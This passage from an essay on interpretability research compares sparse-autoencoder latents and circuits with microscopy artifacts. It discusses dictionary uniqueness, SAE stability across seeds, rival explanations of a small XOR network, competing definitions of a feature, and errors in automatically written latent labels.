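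Fixing the attention patterns hides other steps. If a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but it omits the more interesting part of the mechanism, which is how the model found the name by looking for what had followed "Aunt" before.

Arora and colleagues traced circuits through the network's own neurons, so they needed no substitute model and no error terms. Researchers who test those circuits by changing neuron activations still have to check that the changes do not push later layers into a state that no text would produce.

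## Where the analogy between specimen and network fails

Researchers can suppress a latent, watch the output change, and then restore the network exactly, which is impossible with a fixed cell because it is dead. Some differences between networks and specimens only change which check a researcher should use. The lack of an agreed definition of a feature weakens the analogy more, because it leaves open what would count as an artifact.

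### Researchers can copy and rerun a network

A microscopist can fix a cell only once, so when Nanninga compared fixed with unfixed bacteria, he had to use two batches of cells and assume that they were alike beforehand. An interpretability researcher can compare two treatments on the same network and the same input. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, a note on why artificial networks are easier to study than brains, points out that researchers can also record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, often millions, without any lab work.

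Even with exact access to a network, researchers get only numbers and still have to infer what the numbers do. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* says that the arithmetic of the company's own models is fully known, but that nobody can say why it leads to the models' behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which totals wrap around as hours do on a clock. A person would add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which amounts to treating numbers as rotations. Researchers could have read every weight from the start, yet they understood the method only in retrospect.

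Exact access to a network's activations weakens the analogy for claims about the numbers themselves. A researcher can check whether an SAE reconstructs an activation vector to within 5% by subtracting one vector from the other, but a microscopist has no equivalent way to compare a slide with the living cell. Subtraction can't check the claim that a network adds by rotating, so the researcher has to test the claim's predictions, as a biologist would. For claims of that kind, exact access mostly allows better comparisons, because the researcher can use the same network and input before and after a single change.

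### Most methods leave the network alone

Fixation changes the cell, but computing a gradient map or training a probe leaves the network's weights and activations unchanged. Interventions and replacement models are exceptions. The faults of maps and probes therefore look more like Einstein's face appearing in averaged noise, an error that comes from processing the images, than like membranes folding in a fixative.

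Errors of processing are easier to undo than errors of preparation. Once the disputed HIV images became public, Heymann could reprocess them his own way. If the freezing had damaged the protein, the damage would have been in every image and no reprocessing would have removed it. Someone who doubts an attribution map can always run a new analysis, as Heymann could, because the original network is still there.

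This affects which part of microscopy to use as a model more than it weakens the analogy, because microscopists also reconstruct images. For maps and probes, cryo-EM safeguards such as running the procedure on noise are a better guide than Nanninga's change of fixative.

### Fitting a method to the specimen

The uranium and lead salts that darken a thin section have the same chemistry whatever the tissue. Even an antibody stain, which manufacturers raise against a chosen protein, doesn't change to fit the slide. An SAE, by contrast, is fitted to the activations it will then describe. Training one with 73,728 latents for one layer of Gemma-2-2B adjusts about 340 million weights.

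The analogy again holds for cryo-EM, because its software also fits each image to a template. Microscopists test for the resulting bias by running the software on noise, and interpretability researchers use control tasks and randomized networks to test for similar bias in probes and SAEs.

Fitting also raises a problem that staining doesn't, because several solutions may fit the data equally well. Two technicians who stain neighbouring sections in the same way expect much the same picture, but two SAEs that differ only in their random seed can have largely different latents. A researcher would therefore like to know whether the data determine a latent before asking whether it is real.

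### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Mathematicians worked on this question long before SAEs existed. Suppose that the dictionary D is already known, and that each activation vector is a sum of at most k of its directions. The spark of D is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them adds up to zero without every coefficient being zero. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition for each vector to have only one description:

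spark(D) > 2k

If two lists z and z′, each with at most k nonzero entries, produce the same vector, then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If no 2k directions are dependent, z − z′ must be all zeros, so the two lists are the same.

For example, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) have a spark of 3, because any two are linearly independent but all three are not. The condition holds when k is 1 but fails when k is 2, and the vector (3, 4) can then be written either as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third.

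An SAE also has to learn the dictionary, and a high spark isn't enough for that. *Position* (2025), which argues that SAE research should prioritize consistent features, adds the requirement that the concepts occur in sufficiently diverse amounts and combinations. The data then determine the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the latents. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a related theorem that holds even if there are more features than dimensions and their number is unknown. Its conditions include a limit on the number of features per data point and at least as many data points as features.

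These results are hard to apply to a real SAE. Computing the spark is NP-hard, so nobody can check it for a dictionary of many thousands of directions. The spark condition also assumes perfect reconstruction. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are independent, so they count as distinct under the spark condition. But unit vectors along them are only 0.45 apart, and an SAE that tolerates errors of that size can use either.

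A stricter condition, the restricted isometry property, allows for error. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse list z. If δ is small, lists that differ a lot produce vectors that differ a lot. Checking every possible combination of latents is impractical here too, so Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, require the property only for combinations that the data produce. They proved that two SAEs that satisfy this version will have nearly the same directions and nearly the same latent values, as long as their reconstruction error is low and the concepts occur in enough different combinations.

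The theorem requires, among other things, that for each concept, two inputs can share that concept and no other. Feature absorption arises in data that break this rule. Any two inputs with the concept "short" also share "starts with S", so the theorem offers no guarantee for the true pair of concepts. The earlier calculation showed that a merged dictionary reconstructs the same data equally well.

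Nelson and colleagues also showed that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable activations. For some dictionaries, two equally accurate encoders can activate different latents on the same input. They therefore measured the stability of both the dictionary and the activations across random seeds. In the table, "directions" is the average cosine similarity between paired latents, and "activity" is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. The artificial data had 4,096 planted directions in 768 dimensions, and the real activations came from Pythia-160M.

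| SAE design | Directions, artificial | Activity, artificial | Directions, Pythia | Activity, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Also a penalty on overlapping directions | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Also an encoder with several steps | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The artificial data put the standard design at a disadvantage, because about half of the planted concepts in each vector had negative strengths, which TopK can't represent. The last row shows that the design that was almost perfectly stable on artificial data was the least stable on Pythia, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error there. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training it. Real activations also may not be sparse sums of directions, as Choi and colleagues suggested about their own results.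 If so, there may be no correct dictionary for different runs to agree on.

Nelson and colleagues call stability a "bare minimum" for finding a network's true mechanism, because if two SAEs yield different mechanisms, at least one must be wrong. This reasoning holds only if a network has one true mechanism.

### Rival explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to search almost completely. Their main example takes two bits, x and y, passes them through two hidden layers of three neurons each, and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. Simpler logic gates can produce XOR in many ways, including these two:

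(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)

(x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)

A made-up network shows why it can be hard to say which one a network uses. Let four neurons compute

p = x + y

q = ReLU(x + y − 1)

r = ReLU(x − y)

s = ReLU(y − x)

and let the output be ½(p − 2q) + ½(r + s), with anything above ¼ counting as 1. If a researcher removes r and s, the output is ½ when it should be 1 and 0 when it should be 0, so p and q give every right answer by the first formula. If the researcher removes p and q instead, r and s give every right answer by the second. Someone who found only one pair would have a circuit (a part of the network that does the task by itself) with no errors and a clear account of how it works.

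Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions. They began by listing every circuit in the network that computes XOR perfectly, then looked for logic gates that matched the activity of each circuit's neurons. A neuron can match more than one gate. On the four possible inputs, p has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2, so it is an OR gate if the cutoff is 0.5 and an AND gate if the cutoff is 1.5. Each neuron's interpretation also had to fit those of the neurons before it, which excludes many combinations. Even so, the 85 perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

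They then started from the algorithm and looked for places in the network where it might run. They tested each candidate by activation patching, checking whether the output changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. They had listed 56 formulas for XOR but tried only two in this example. Both passed perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether. They could already read every weight and try every circuit, so neither better access nor more interventions of this kind would have shown which explanation was correct.

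As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. No trained network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and preferring the sparsest circuit did not narrow the choice to one.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem. Some of the rival explanations may each describe only part of a redundant network, as in the made-up example, where the network computes both formulas and averages them. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and justify anything it leaves out. Two bits also give only four distinct inputs (apart from the noise added in training), so gates that would behave differently in a richer task can be indistinguishable here. Training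 a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four gates.

Larger networks may have the same problem. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that different circuits with the same function also exist in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports that the rival circuits in its experiments were not interchangeable. Choosing the wrong circuit may matter little if the rivals do the same thing, but if they don't, two reasonable analyses can lead to different predictions.

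### No agreed definition of a feature

Biologists who disagreed about mesosomes were answering the same yes-or-no question, whether living bacteria contain these folds. Interpretability researchers don't agree on what a feature is. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) considers three working definitions without settling on one: any function of the input, a property that people can interpret, or a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls the concept of a feature "central yet elusive". According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), researchers use "feature" for neurons, directions, elements of an SAE's dictionary and nodes in a circuit.

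Whether something is a feature can depend on the definition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses the term for any representation that corresponds to a human concept, and changing that representation should change the related behaviour. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then the latent for "Stark" in a random network is one. It hardly qualifies under the paper's definition, because a random network has no meaningful behaviour involving "Stark".

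*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a representation's vehicle, such as a neuron or a direction, from its content, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. People use "feature" for both, which causes some avoidable confusion. The dispute is about whether the network uses a given direction as a unit, and about what fixes that direction's content. Nobody doubts that the direction exists, in the way that any line through a cell exists.

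### Three views of what an artifact would be

Realists hold that features are units that the network itself computes with. Cammarata holds a confident version of this view, in which the network's own neurons and circuits are the parts of it that people can understand. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history suggests that a neuron's apparently unrelated functions may have developed from one another rather than being grouped arbitrarily. But he also acknowledges that his estimate of how many neurons have one main job depends on what counts as "one thing", although a neuron can still be real if the number of its jobs depends on how they are counted.

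*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a more general argument for realism by adapting the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that a theory's success would be a miracle if the things it describes did not exist. The paper concedes that there may be no direct test of whether a feature is real. The argument is harder to apply when several theories succeed equally. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which start from different basic quantities and make the same predictions.

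Pragmatists judge a feature by what it helps people predict or control. Two large research teams have moved towards this standard in practice. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to work measured by performance on proxy tasks. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from decomposing whole networks to research with nearer uses in safety, along with work at different levels of abstraction. These were decisions about priorities, and neither commits the team to the view that features aren't real.

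The mesosome shows the weakness of a purely practical standard. Mesosome-like structures are useful for detecting damage in bacteria, but biologists can still say that healthy living cells don't have them. A pragmatist could reply that the mesosome isn't useful for other tasks, such as predicting how bacteria divide, but that reply works only if someone thinks to try those tasks.

Pluralists think that several descriptions of a network can be equally true. Williams and colleagues argue against what they call the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is correct, and a component at one level is a whole mechanism at the next. On this view, a wider dictionary that splits one latent into several narrower ones may only have changed the magnification. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly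 argues, in formal terms, that an interpretation can't be unique because it depends on a chosen level of abstraction, and that at the lowest level every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself.

In the XOR experiment, Méloux and colleagues deliberately held the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed, but their explanations still disagreed about which gates the same network used, or where it used them. Pluralism about levels therefore doesn't explain the disagreement.

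The latent for "starts with S" that is inactive on "short" shows how the views differ in practice.

| View of features | When a latent is an artifact | The latent that misses "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Units the network computes with | The network uses no such unit | An artifact if later layers read the first letter separately from the word |
| Useful descriptions | It predicts or controls no better than a cheap substitute | A failure for spelling tasks, but perhaps adequate for other uses |
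| One of several true descriptions | It misdescribes the network at the level and for the purpose in question | Acceptable in an inventory of words, but misleading in an account of spelling |

The three views agree about many of the worst cases. A guided backpropagation map that looks the same for "dog" and "cat" does not explain the choice between them by any of these standards. The views disagree mostly about merged and split latents. Pluralism seems the most reasonable view of those, provided that researchers state the level and purpose before they look at the result, since otherwise almost any latent could count as true at some level.

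The analogy weakens because a biologist can ask whether a mesosome is an artifact and expect an answer, whereas the same question about a latent is incomplete until someone says what the latent is supposed to show. Once the claim is specific, for instance that suppressing a latent will stop a model from naming the first letter of "short", it is either true or false, and researchers can test it in the same ways as before.

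### Real latents with wrong labels

A latent can be stable, useful and part of the network's computation and still be labelled incorrectly. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish breaking a network into components from describing what the components do, which includes labelling them. Researchers usually have a language model write the descriptions. *DECODE* (2026) points out that there are no correct descriptions to check these against, and that different language models often write contradictory descriptions of the same latent.

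A common error is a label that is too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a latent that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the text happens to follow "Hello", the language model writing the label will probably write "the name Tom", and the label will get a perfect score when tested on the same text. If only 20 of every 100 Toms in ordinary writing follow "Hello", the label covers every case in which the latent is active, but four out of five of its predictions are wrong. In an informal check, the researchers had language models convert labels into exact search patterns and compared these with the latents' activity. About half of the labels were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

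Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, found labels that were too broad in another way. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one to the other exactly, so a researcher can change only the script of a sentence. For 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, Karne recorded which latents in Gemma-3-27B were active at the last token of each.

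The latents themselves followed meaning fairly well. Karne measured the overlap between two sentences as the number of latents active on both divided by the number active on either. The overlap averaged 0.39 for an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. If 14 latents are active on each sentence, the paraphrases share about eight and the unrelated sentences about three.

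Karne then selected latents that were active on both the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase and had labels describing a topic or meaning. These latents missed the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English, and in Cyrillic Serbian up to 1.35 times as often as in Latin Serbian. The labels did not indicate this, so someone monitoring a model with a latent labelled "violent content" might not realize that the latent works poorly in Serbian.

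The fourfold figure is an upper bound, as Karne notes, because the selection favoured latents that respond to English and Russian. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts does not have this bias. Reading only the last token may also have inflated the number of misses, since a latent active only earlier in the sentence would count as inactive.

Wrong labels can also make a good method look bad. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained language models to describe latents and compared the descriptions with existing labels. The paper attributed 43.5% of the apparent errors to poor labels and only 27% to real mistakes by the trained models. Most of the rest involved latents that were active too rarely to describe well, or a language model that judged the answers wrongly. One latent was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not", but it had been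 labeled as responding to technical terms.

Label errors are easier to fix than the other errors in this section, because a researcher can rewrite a label without retraining anything. Passages that activate a latent can show that its label is too narrow, but showing that it is too broad requires passages that fit the label and don't activate the latent. For example, if a latent labeled "Tom" is active only when "Tom" follows "Hello", a researcher would need passages where "Tom" follows other words to find the error.
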